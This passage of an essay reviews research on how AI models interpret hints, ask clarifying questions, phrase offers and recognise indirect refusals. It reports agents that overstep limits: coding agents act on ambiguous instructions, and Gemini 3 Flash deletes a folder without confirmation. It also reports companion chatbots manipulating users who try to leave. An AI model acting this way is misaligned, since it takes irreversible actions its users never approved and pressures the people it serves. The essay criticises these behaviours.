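The researchers apply this standard to explicit instructions, but it also helps with hints. When a user says "These old drafts are cluttering up the folder", the assistant may assume they want the drafts deleted, but it can't confirm this by looking at the folder. It can move the drafts to the bin and tell the user, who then has time to object. It has to ask before deleting them permanently, because an objection afterwards would come too late.

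Zhao and colleagues find a precedent in American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. According to a 1958 statement of that law, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" is ordinarily not authorised to act. Hints nearly always allow conflicting interpretations, which is often why people use them. If the assistant deletes the drafts in response to a hint, it can't point to any instruction, and the user loses both the files and the option of saying the hint wasn't a request.

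Under this standard, the assistant can still do most of a task for hinters, who would like it to act without being asked directly. It can draft the email, list the files or fill the shopping basket, and leave only the final step to the user. The hinter then has to approve something instead of requesting it, which is probably easier.

An assistant can sometimes act on an indirect remark without asking first. The user may have given standing permission, such as "If I call something clutter, delete it." Waiting for an answer could also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an email is due to go out in one minute and the user types "Hm, I think that's the wrong client." The assistant should hold the email, because that is easier to reverse than sending it, and tell the user that it has done so.

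Users can only undo an action if they know it happened. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a way to reverse their actions, those that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted when a search reported a second matching record, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. An assistant that acts on a hint should therefore always say what it assumed, even if the change seems obvious.

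### Models notice ambiguity but rarely ask

Models can often recognise that a request is ambiguous, but they rarely ask the user to clarify it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

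The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous. A reply that named the actress in each film would count as a direct answer, although many users would prefer it to a clarifying question. The models were also old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Still, the difference between 60% and 5% is large, and Su and Cardie plausibly suggest that it arises because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, which does little to encourage models to reveal uncertainty.

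Asking more questions can improve or worsen an assistant's answers. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave open models planning puzzles in which the user had unstated goals. None of the models asked a question unprompted, which isn't surprising because the prompt told them to name the goals. When the models had to ask questions first, Google's Gemma rose from 13% to 42% fully correct answers on a block-stacking puzzle, but Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on one about planetary rovers.

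After asking questions, the models more often added goals that the user didn't have. Qwen did this in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. This may be partly because another model played the user and sometimes gave false information. But the models may also ask good questions and then read too much into the answers.

Failing to ask matters most when an agent can do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks that involved operating live software systems, with instructions that left out important details. When it wasn't clear which system the user meant, the agents guessed. Contrary to what the threshold recommends, they barely became more cautious as the possible damage grew, and they overstepped most often on the operations that were hardest to undo.

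*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleting everything in a documents folder without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The instruction was explicit, but an agent that doesn't pause before such a deletion is unlikely to pause before acting on an ambiguous remark.

Newer models do better on at least one kind of ambiguity. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, agents had to act on a record, but two records fitted the user's description. The search results showed one record and listed the total as two. On average, 36 earlier agents acted on the visible record in 54% of runs. Three newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested in October 2026, always looked up the other record and never acted.

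More reasoning also helped one of OpenAI's open models, which looked up the second record in less than 10% of runs at low effort and more than 90% at high effort. By contrast, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked users fewer questions as they reasoned more. Both can be true if reasoning makes models better at finding information in records but also more willing to settle an ambiguous request without asking. When a user hints, the missing information is what the user wants, so a model may need to ask no matter how well it searches.

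### Training models to ask better questions

Instructions alone don't reliably teach a model when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) shows this with questions about financial tables. Someone might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A small Qwen model that had to ask for clarification on every question did worse than one that never asked. When the model could choose, it asked about clear questions more often than about ambiguous ones.

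Their training method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the rewards they earn. The model gets a reward for a correct answer and two others:

- **When to ask:** The model gains 0.3 for asking about a question that the dataset labels ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. It gains and loses nothing for answering a clear question directly.
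- **How to ask:** A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward depends on log P(answer | with reply) − log P(answer | without reply), so a question earns more if the reply makes the correct answer more likely.

"Which period are you asking about?" is a more useful question than "Could you provide more context?" because the answer tells the assistant which figure the user wants. A user asked for more context may only repeat the original question.

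The table shows how often different versions of the model asked, and how closely their answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompted to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
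| CIGAsk without the reward for how to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |

CIGAsk gives the best answers, but it asks many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about three in five of its clarifying questions would go to users whose question was already clear. The version without the reward for when to ask interrupts users much less often, and its answer score is only 0.06 lower. That score doesn't account for the user's time, so which version is better depends on C<sub>ask</sub>.

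CIGAsk learns when to ask from people's labels of which requests are ambiguous, and Li and colleagues warn that the model may behave unevenly with users whose phrasing conventions differ. The labels are a bigger problem for hints, because a single label for "The introduction feels a bit long" would teach the model one group's convention about directness, which it would then apply to everyone. The researchers also used only English data and a simulated user who always knew the answer.

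Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) avoid ambiguity labels in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed 1 to 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs, had a model ask a simulated user about what was missing, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. This reward is a practical substitute for the value of a question, which they define as the expected quality of the result after hearing the answer minus the expected quality of acting now.

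Training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when the simulated user answered every question. Without any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than better guessing.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a picture and tried to get the assistant to reproduce it, answering as many questions as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer matches. But they read and wrote more in total, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer.

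This is good evidence that models can learn what to ask, but weaker evidence that they can learn whether to ask. In the study with people, the assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant chose to stop. When the trained models had to decide when to stop in simulation, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The participants also had the target picture in front of them, while someone who finds their introduction "a bit long" may not yet know what they want. A user who hints to avoid spelling things out could well find one long question that calls for a detailed answer more burdensome than two short ones.

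## Asking and offering without pressure

An assistant that has decided to ask or offer something still has to choose the words. Suppose it has shortened the introduction and now asks, "Shall I also shorten the conclusion?" The offer is a favour, but it is also what Brown and Levinson call a face-threatening act, because it imposes on the user's negative face by giving them a decision they didn't ask for. Advice imposes more, because it tells them what they ought to do. It can also threaten their positive face by implying that they did something badly.

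The user then has to accept or decline. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) point out in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* that declining is also a face-threatening act. Someone used to Ask Culture types "no" and forgets about it, but a user who finds an outright refusal rude has to think of an excuse or give in.

Let *v* be the value of the extra work to the user and *r* the discomfort of refusing it, measured on the same scale. The user will accept whenever *v* > −*r*. Suppose the assistant offers to shorten a conclusion, and the shorter version is worth −1 because the user likes the present one and would have to check the new one. The user declines if *r* is 0.2 but accepts if *r* is 2, and then ends up worse off than if the assistant had never offered. The assistant sees only a "yes, please" and may conclude that users like its offers.

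### How badly people judge the cost of a refusal

The main evidence that people find it hard to refuse requests comes from studies in which participants asked strangers for favours. Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake reported six studies of requests for help in *If you need help, just ask* (2008). In the early ones, participants guessed how many people they would have to approach, then asked strangers to lend them a phone, help with a questionnaire, or walk with them towards the campus gym. Participants overestimated the number by 50%, according to *Francis Flynn* (2008), a summary from Flynn's business school, Stanford GSB. Charity fundraisers also overestimated how many people they would have to ask, and they expected the average donation to be $17 smaller than it was.

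The later studies looked for the cause. People who imagined asking for help thought it would be much easier to refuse than people who imagined being asked did. The askers focused on how much trouble it would be for the other person to say yes, and thought too little about how awkward it would be to say no. They also expected a meaningful look to work better than a direct question, but the potential helpers said they were much more likely to help if asked directly, because that is so awkward to refuse. An assistant's offer can be awkward to refuse for the same reason if it is phrased as a direct question, such as "Shall I also shorten the conclusion?"

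Vanessa Bohns has since reviewed a series of such studies in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*. She reports that participants approached more than 14,000 strangers and underestimated compliance by 48% on average.

Written requests turned out differently. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had students make the same requests face to face and by email. The first was to fill in a questionnaire. The second was to edit a document for free, and the students made it to people who had already agreed to do a paid task.

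| Request | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, face to face | 5.1 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| Questionnaire, by email | 5.5 of 10 | 0.2 of 10 |
| Editing, face to face | 4.4 of 7 | 5.4 of 7 |
| Editing, by email | 4.1 of 7 | 2.4 of 7 |

The last figure rests on only 44 people, because most of those who got the email never did the paid task.

The emails probably don't show that users can easily turn an assistant down, even though a chat window is also text. Recipients found refusing by email only somewhat less uncomfortable than refusing in person, and the gap was explained by their distrust of an email from a stranger. Someone who has pasted their report into an assistant has already trusted it with something.

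Distrust doesn't always make refusing easier. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on advisers who admit that they have a personal stake in their advice. The admission can make people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing now means denying the adviser a benefit. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, identifies another source of pressure through three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money. A patient whose doctor has mentioned a fee for recruiting people to a drug trial may worry that saying no will sound like an accusation.

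### Whether people find it hard to refuse a machine

Both kinds of pressure may not carry over to software, since an assistant has no commission to lose and most people presumably don't think they can insult it. But some people are polite to programs even when the programs behave badly.

The best evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six of these apps. It did the same thing 200 times per app: it chatted briefly, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

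The researchers then tested five such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
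| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer, but the plea that seems most likely to cause guilt had the smallest effect, and guilt didn't explain the effect of any of them. People stayed for the "one more thing" out of curiosity. Some of the extra messages came from people angrily telling the chatbot off.

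Politeness played a part too. The researchers read 250 of the chats that continued after the goodbye. In about 43% the person answered politely, and in about 75% they said again that they were leaving. After repeated pleas, one person told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." These percentages leave out everyone who closed the chat, so they overstate how polite people are in general. Companion apps, unlike document editors, also encourage users to treat the program as someone with feelings. Still, some of these people softened their refusals after only a quarter of an hour with the chatbot. None of these studies compared how hard it is to decline the same offer from a person and from an assistant, so the size of *r* for a machine is a guess. It is probably smaller than for a colleague, but above zero for the users who mind refusing most.

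An assistant's makers can't rely on complaints to learn whether its replies pressure users. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies they had tested to another 1,137 people, who rated the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, as more manipulative than a neutral one. But it made them no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it.

Most of these apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they earn more from longer sessions. The sixth app, Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation and produced no manipulative replies, though one app is limited evidence. The Model Spec addresses this motive in its rule against upselling, under the heading "No other objectives". OpenAI describes the rule as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. An assistant that follows it could tell a user that a feature they want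 needs a paid plan, but it shouldn't steer the conversation towards the plan.

The rule is about why an assistant makes an offer, but a well-meant offer can still be badly worded. For example, "Readers do tend to give up on long introductions" pressures the user to accept an edit, even if nobody earns anything from it.

### "But you are free to refuse"

An obvious remedy is to tell the user they can say no. Psychologists have studied this wording for years, mostly as a way to make people more likely to agree to requests.

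In the usual experiment, a person asks strangers for something like bus fare, and with half of them adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis found that adding these words raised compliance. It covered 42 studies and 22,000 people, according to VICE's *Get What You Want From People by Making Them Think They Have a Choice*. *Free to Say No* (2017) reports two later field experiments in which "feel free to say no" also raised compliance with requests to complete a survey or lend a stranger a phone.

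However, telling people they are free to refuse may not make them more likely to agree. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But they judged only seven studies to be at low risk of bias, and the average effect in those was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The effect was also stronger face to face, so it could easily be negligible in a chat window.

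If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the phrase honestly. Under the rule *v* > −*r*, making refusal easier can only reduce the number of people who accept. A phrase that increases acceptance must therefore also do something else, perhaps make the asker seem considerate and the favour more appealing. This need not feel like pressure. In one experiment, Carpenter and Pascual found that requests with the added phrase seemed less threatening than either direct or polite ones, and also got more compliance. So an assistant could add "no pressure at all!" to every offer, leave users feeling free to refuse, and still get more of them to accept things they don't need.

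Schlund and colleagues tried giving people words to refuse with. An experimenter asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room, which most people say they would rather not do. The experimenter told some students that they could refuse if they liked, and told others to say "I'd rather not" if they wanted to refuse.

| | Told they could refuse | Told how to refuse |
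|---|---|---|
| Felt free to say no, first study (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| Felt free to say no, second study | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| Handed over the phone, first study | 80% | 70% |
| Handed over the phone, second study | 83% | 78% |

The first study had 174 students and the second had 323. The differences in how free students felt were small but statistically significant. The differences in compliance were not significant, even with both studies combined, though they were in the direction expected if refusing had become easier. At least 70% of students handed over their phones whichever wording they heard. Wording helps a little, but an assistant does better to avoid putting users in a position where they have to refuse.

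### Polite and direct advice from a chatbot

Advice can also fail by provoking reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined, for example, that they had resolved to eat better because of high blood pressure but now felt like fast food. They told a chatbot they planned to eat it, and the chatbot tried to dissuade them in one of three styles. The direct version said "You should not eat" the meal and named a better one. The polite version asked whether they had considered something lighter. The third let slip its disapproval and then corrected itself, repeatedly saying "um".

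| | Direct | Polite | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

One participant wrote that the direct version "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Some people found the slips funny or human, while others found them shaming.

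Here again, the wording that felt least threatening influenced people the most. This is welcome when the user has already chosen the goal, as in these scenarios. But when the assistant is only guessing that someone wants a shorter conclusion, a polite suggestion isn't neutral, because its politeness can sway them.

The experiment's direct version was a command, so it did not test how people respond to a bare fact, such as how much salt the meal contains, which is the comparison that would help most. Participants also only imagined their decisions, so we don't know what they would really have eaten. Some found the polite chatbot dull, and one said they "would probably just forget about it". Being easy to forget is a weakness in a health coach, but it is close to ideal for an offer the user is supposed to be able to ignore.

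Being curt isn't a good way to avoid pressuring users. In a map-reading task in *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people who used a friendly chatbot were more satisfied and found the right building more often than people who used a terse one. But people who had only written directions and no chatbot did best, so sometimes the user just needs the information.

### Wording offers and questions

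No experiment has tested the rules below as a set. They follow from the evidence above and from the aim of keeping *r* low.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Let an ignored offer lapse | "Shall I also shorten the conclusion?" | "The conclusion repeats some of this. I've left it alone, but I can trim it too." |
| Include doing nothing among the choices | "Should I cut it to 250 words or 200?" | "It could go down to 250 or 200 words, or stay at 400, which is within the limit." |
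| Ask for a fact instead of a demand | "Do you want me to cut the introduction?" | "Is there a word limit?" |
| Give the reason and leave out "should" | "You should cut the second paragraph." | "The second paragraph makes the same point as the first." |
| Say what the offer is | "There's one more change that would really help." | "The title is longer than the journal allows." |
| Never count silence as a yes | "I'll send this at noon unless you tell me not to." | "The email is in your drafts, ready to send." |

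Asking about a word limit is especially useful with people who hint, because they can answer "300" and get the text shortened without having to ask for it. The question doesn't disadvantage direct speakers. If there is no limit, the assistant can still show a shorter version.

When an assistant shows finished work, a user who finds refusing rude may feel bad about wasting it. If the assistant writes "I've gone ahead and written you a shorter version! What do you think?", it is asking the user to judge its effort, and polite people will praise it. The assistant can instead write "Here is a 250-word version. Your original is unchanged", without asking for a reaction.

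An assistant should also make an offer only once. If the user ignores the remark about the conclusion and asks about the references, the assistant should answer only that question, without adding "And would you still like me to look at the conclusion?" Asking again forces a user who was avoiding an explicit refusal to give one. The assistant can return to the subject if the facts change. If the report later turns out to be 150 words over its limit, for example, the assistant can say so and mention that the conclusion is the easiest place to cut them.

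Some questions need an answer, such as whether to permanently delete the old drafts. For these, the assistant can borrow from Schlund and colleagues and give the user words for refusing. If it asks "Is it all right if I delete these now?", the user has to work out how to say no. The assistant could instead write "Reply 'keep' or 'delete'. They'll stay in the folder until you do", which supplies the wording and lists the harmless choice first.

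Fewer users will accept a gentle offer, and some of those who don't will have wanted the work done. In Flynn and Lake's last study, participants wrongly expected a flyer to get them more completed questionnaires than asking aloud. Losing some acceptances hardly matters when the offer is to shorten a conclusion slightly, but if the user is about to lose a day's work because their backups have stopped, the assistant should say so plainly and ask whether to restart them. With someone who has shown that they don't mind saying no, it can skip most of the gentle phrasing and just type "Conclusion too?"

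## Recognising refusals that are not stated

When an assistant offers to shorten a conclusion, many users who don't want this will never type "no". They may write "maybe later", mention a meeting, or just ask about the references. Any of these can be a soft refusal, and an assistant that waits for the word "no" will miss it and offer again. An assistant can also be wrong to take "no" as final, because some people decline at first out of courtesy even when they would like to accept.

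### How people refuse

The best-known comparison of Japanese and American refusals is a 1990 study by Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz. Takahashi and Beebe summarise its findings in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*. Americans typically began with something positive ("I would like to"), then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese speakers refusing an equal often left out the positive opening and went from an apology to an excuse. Japanese speakers also apologised more than Americans to people of higher status and less to people of lower status, and their excuses were often much less specific.

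The order of a reply's parts matters because a refusal may begin with "I'd love to". A vague excuse may be customary, so it doesn't necessarily mean the refusal is half-hearted.

Takahashi and Beebe also collected refusals of their own, using a questionnaire with 12 situations, such as an employee asking for a raise and a cleaner offering to pay for a broken vase. Twenty Japanese and 20 American respondents wrote answers in their own languages. The table shows the average number of times a respondent used each strategy across all 12 situations.

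| Strategy | Example | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "No", "I can't" | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Excuse or reason | "I'm busy" | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | "I'm sorry" | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Avoidance | Hedging, a joke, a change of subject | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Talking the other person out of it | "Never mind" | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Alternative | "Maybe we could come by later" | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Acceptance that works as a refusal | A vague or unenthusiastic yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |

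Both the American and Japanese respondents relied mostly on excuses, so a reason for not doing something is probably the most useful sign of a refusal in either language. Even the Americans used a direct form only about four times in 12 situations. The Japanese respondents used avoidance almost three times as often as the Americans. In a chat, avoidance might look like a hedge or a change of topic.

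Their classification also includes promises such as "I'll come next time". A vague promise can cause serious trouble if the hearer takes it literally. Takahashi and Beebe describe how President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to limit textile exports to the United States. Sato replied "Zensho shimasu", which the interpreter translated as "I'll take care of it". From a politician, the phrase is a polite refusal. Nixon was angry when nothing happened.

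Language learners may refuse more bluntly than they would like. Ten less proficient Japanese learners living in the United States used direct forms 6.0 times on average, more than either group in the table. Takahashi and Beebe think they said "I can't" so often because it was simple. An assistant that gets a flat "I can't" from someone writing in a second language shouldn't conclude that the person always refuses so openly.

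*Eliciting Refusals* (2003) points out that questionnaires, among their other weaknesses, typically give respondents only one turn. In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama used spoken role plays with eight pairs of speakers from each country, and both groups negotiated their refusals over several turns. The Americans frequently offered alternative plans in the role plays, but in the questionnaire the Japanese did so more than twice as often as the Americans. The list of refusal strategies is therefore more useful to an assistant than any national profile.

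### Why a refusal doesn't need the word "no"

*Just Say No?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) argues that indirect refusals are normal and that people understand them. It criticises date-rape prevention courses that taught young women to refuse sex with a plain "no" and no explanation. Its evidence comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, which shows that people usually accept invitations quickly and simply but put more effort into refusing them.

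In one recording, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. After a pause of 0.4 seconds, she says, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already." Her reply contains all four features that Kitzinger and Frith describe as typical of refusals: a delay, a preface ("well"), a palliative that softens the refusal ("it'd be great") and an account, or reason ("we promised Carol already"). Her reason implies that she can't come, which avoids suggesting that she doesn't want to.

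The recordings also show how hearers respond. In one, someone offered to teach another person to program and got the answer "I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved". The first speaker tried to persuade the other person by saying that it was really interesting, so they must have realised that the answer was a refusal. Even a "yes" can sound like a refusal. When someone responded to a request with a weak "yeah", the person asking said "Please", as though the answer had been no.

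The 58 young women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups knew these conventions well. They thought a bare "no" would sound rude or arrogant, and preferred to give an excuse such as illness, offer a compliment, or say something like "maybe sometime in the future". Kitzinger and Frith conclude that men who claim not to understand such refusals are claiming not to know conventions they use themselves.

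This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The recordings were of everyday invitations and requests, and Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that used recordings of real sexual refusals. This gap matters less for an assistant that offers to edit a document, because the recordings contain everyday offers. Most of the refusals recorded by Rossi and colleagues consisted only of a reason, which supports the general point.

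People can be criticised for misunderstanding a refusal when it suits them, and so can companies that make software. A company that makes money when users accept its offers has a motive to treat "maybe later" as permission to ask again tomorrow.

An assistant can't use all of the same cues, however. In speech, a silence of a fifth of a second can suggest that a refusal is coming, but a user who takes ten minutes to reply may just have been away from the screen. A short "ok" is also weak evidence of reluctance, because many people write tersely to assistants. Excuses, compliments followed by "but", and changes of subject are still useful cues in text.

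### How well models read indirect answers

Researchers have long studied the closely related problem of whether an indirect answer to a yes-or-no question means yes or no. *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020) examined 6,327 questions and the remarks that followed them, and found that only 53% of the remarks were direct answers. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (Wang, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) built tests in eight languages and found that training a model on several languages always helped. *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains* (2024) found that the task was still difficult for large language models.

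People find it difficult too, at least without context. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) collected 438 exchanges from film subtitles. In one, the answer to "You hungry?" is "Just black coffee for me", which means no. Two experts labelled 100 of the exchanges, choosing from six labels that included "yes", "no" and "lacking context". Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.70 when the researchers considered only the "yes" and "no" labels.

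Winkler and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write exchanges and label them. When they checked 100 exchanges in each language, the labels were right 65% of the time in English, 55% in Bavarian and 45% in German. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so this result is weak evidence about current assistants. The experts will probably still disagree however good models become, because some answers don't contain enough information to label them reliably.

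Other refusals are clear to an informed reader, but models still miss them. Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Ebisu*, tested 22 models on 94 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors, asking them to place each answer on a five-point scale from strong commitment to strong refusal. Two Japanese financial experts agreed closely on the ratings, with a kappa of 0.88, partly because the researchers had removed exchanges that needed more context. The models frequently confused refusals with neutral or hedged answers, which is much like treating "I'll think about it" as an open question when it means no.

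The position of a refusal can also matter. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examined how models refused harmful requests in Farsi. The models often began with an explanation, and sometimes never stated the refusal. A second model, assigned to judge the replies, missed refusals that did not come at the beginning. An assistant that read users' replies the same way would miss the refusal in "That's kind, and the shorter version does sound better, but I have to hand this in now."

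Tests of indirect refusals are easy to get wrong. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) gave a small Japanese model pairs of direct and indirect refusals, but the indirect ones were usually longer. Models tend to assign longer text a lower total probability, so the test partly measured length. The result was poor, which Braun attributes to the test's design rather than the model.

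### When "no" is a courtesy

A ritual refusal is a polite first "no" that is customary even for someone who means to accept. The Persian system of taarof includes many of these. A guest may decline food twice and accept only the third offer. Taarof also affects offers. A taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", but the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested whether language models know the customs of taarof. Its benchmark, TAAROFBENCH, has 450 role-play scenarios, and taarof is appropriate in 70% of them. In one, a boss gets up for coffee and offers to bring an employee some, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee offers a CEO a traditional tea, and declining could seem disrespectful. The model plays one of the characters, and GPT-4 judges whether its reply fits the custom. GPT-4's judgments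 matched human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50.

The researchers tested five models and three groups of 11 people. Each person answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers are people with a family connection to the language who typically grew up elsewhere.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
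| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians. They scored high where taarof was inappropriate, but so would a model that always answered directly, so those scores don't necessarily show that the models could tell when taarof was appropriate. Polite replies often didn't fit the custom either. A separate program rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% fitted taarof.

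All five models did better when the scenarios were in Persian. Where taarof was expected, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. Removing "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to the larger models. The models apparently contained more information about taarof than they used in English, and using Persian brought out more of it than naming Iran did.

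These results are a poor guide to how well a current assistant would serve an Iranian user. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, and they played Iranian characters. A model playing an employee who declines the boss's coffee is performing a ritual refusal, whereas an assistant has to recognise one from somebody else, usually with less information about the situation. The scenarios also gave the model only one turn, so they didn't test whether it would stop insisting at the right time.

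A newer test covers smaller models but not the leading ones. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 81 Persian customs and beliefs, including taarof and the rule of three offers. Most models accepted descriptions of proper behaviour but also accepted violations. Gemma 3, for instance, accepted 92% of these descriptions but rejected only 31% of the violations. Extra training on Persian text didn't necessarily help. Llama 3.1 rejected 73% of violations, but a version with more Persian training rejected only 30%.

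A model may therefore learn that Iranians insist without learning when insisting is wrong. It could also apply the custom to the wrong person. In one TAAROFBENCH scenario, a guest has declined chocolate several times because they are full, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." By Iranian custom, the guest should accept a piece out of respect, but one non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

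### Which mistake costs more

Kitzinger and Frith's evidence suggests that an assistant should recognise a refusal even when the user doesn't say "no". Taarof suggests that it should sometimes offer again even after the user says "no". The two are compatible because in both cases the hearer understands the refusal by knowing the speaker's conventions. When the assistant doesn't know which conventions apply, it has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong.

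Let *h* be the chance that a refusal hides a wish to accept. C<sub>missed</sub> is the cost to a user who wanted to accept but doesn't get a second offer. C<sub>push</sub> is the cost to a user who really meant no but gets one, and has to refuse again or give in. The expected costs are:

- **Accept the refusal:** *h* × C<sub>missed</sub>
- **Offer again:** (1 − *h*) × C<sub>push</sub>

Offering again is better only if

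*h* > C<sub>push</sub> / (C<sub>push</sub> + C<sub>missed</sub>)

Suppose the assistant has offered to shorten the conclusion, and that C<sub>push</sub> is 1 and C<sub>missed</sub> is 2. The threshold is then 0.33, so the assistant should offer again if it thinks there is an even chance that the refusal is ritual. If the assistant can accept the refusal and still make it very easy for the user to change their mind, C<sub>missed</sub> falls to 0.5. The threshold then rises to 0.67, so at even odds the assistant should accept the refusal.

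The calculation favours second offers because it assumes people answer them sincerely. Under the rule of three offers, the second offer only gets another ritual refusal. The assistant would have to ask a third time, and everyone who meant no would have to refuse three times.

The threshold is much higher for acting against a refusal, for example by sending a report to a client. If the harm of sending it wrongly is rated 10 and the harm of leaving it ready but unsent is rated 0.5, the assistant would need to be more than 95% sure that the user secretly wanted it sent. Native Persian speakers gave the expected response in only 81.8% of the scenarios that called for taarof. This suggests that a single line of text will rarely justify such confidence, although responding as expected 81.8% of the time isn't the same as being 81.8% sure.

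The assistant is also less likely to find out that it was wrong to repeat an offer than that it was wrong to drop one. If a user gives in to a second offer, the assistant sees only an acceptance, whereas a user who regrets declining can come back and ask, though this may be awkward for them.

Kitzinger and Frith discuss the most serious version of this problem, citing surveys in which about 40% of American women students said they had told a date they didn't want sex when they intended to have it. This doesn't entitle a man to ignore a refusal. If he ignores it and she meant it, he commits rape, and if he stops, a woman who does want sex can say so.

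An assistant should therefore accept an ambiguous refusal and leave an easy way back:

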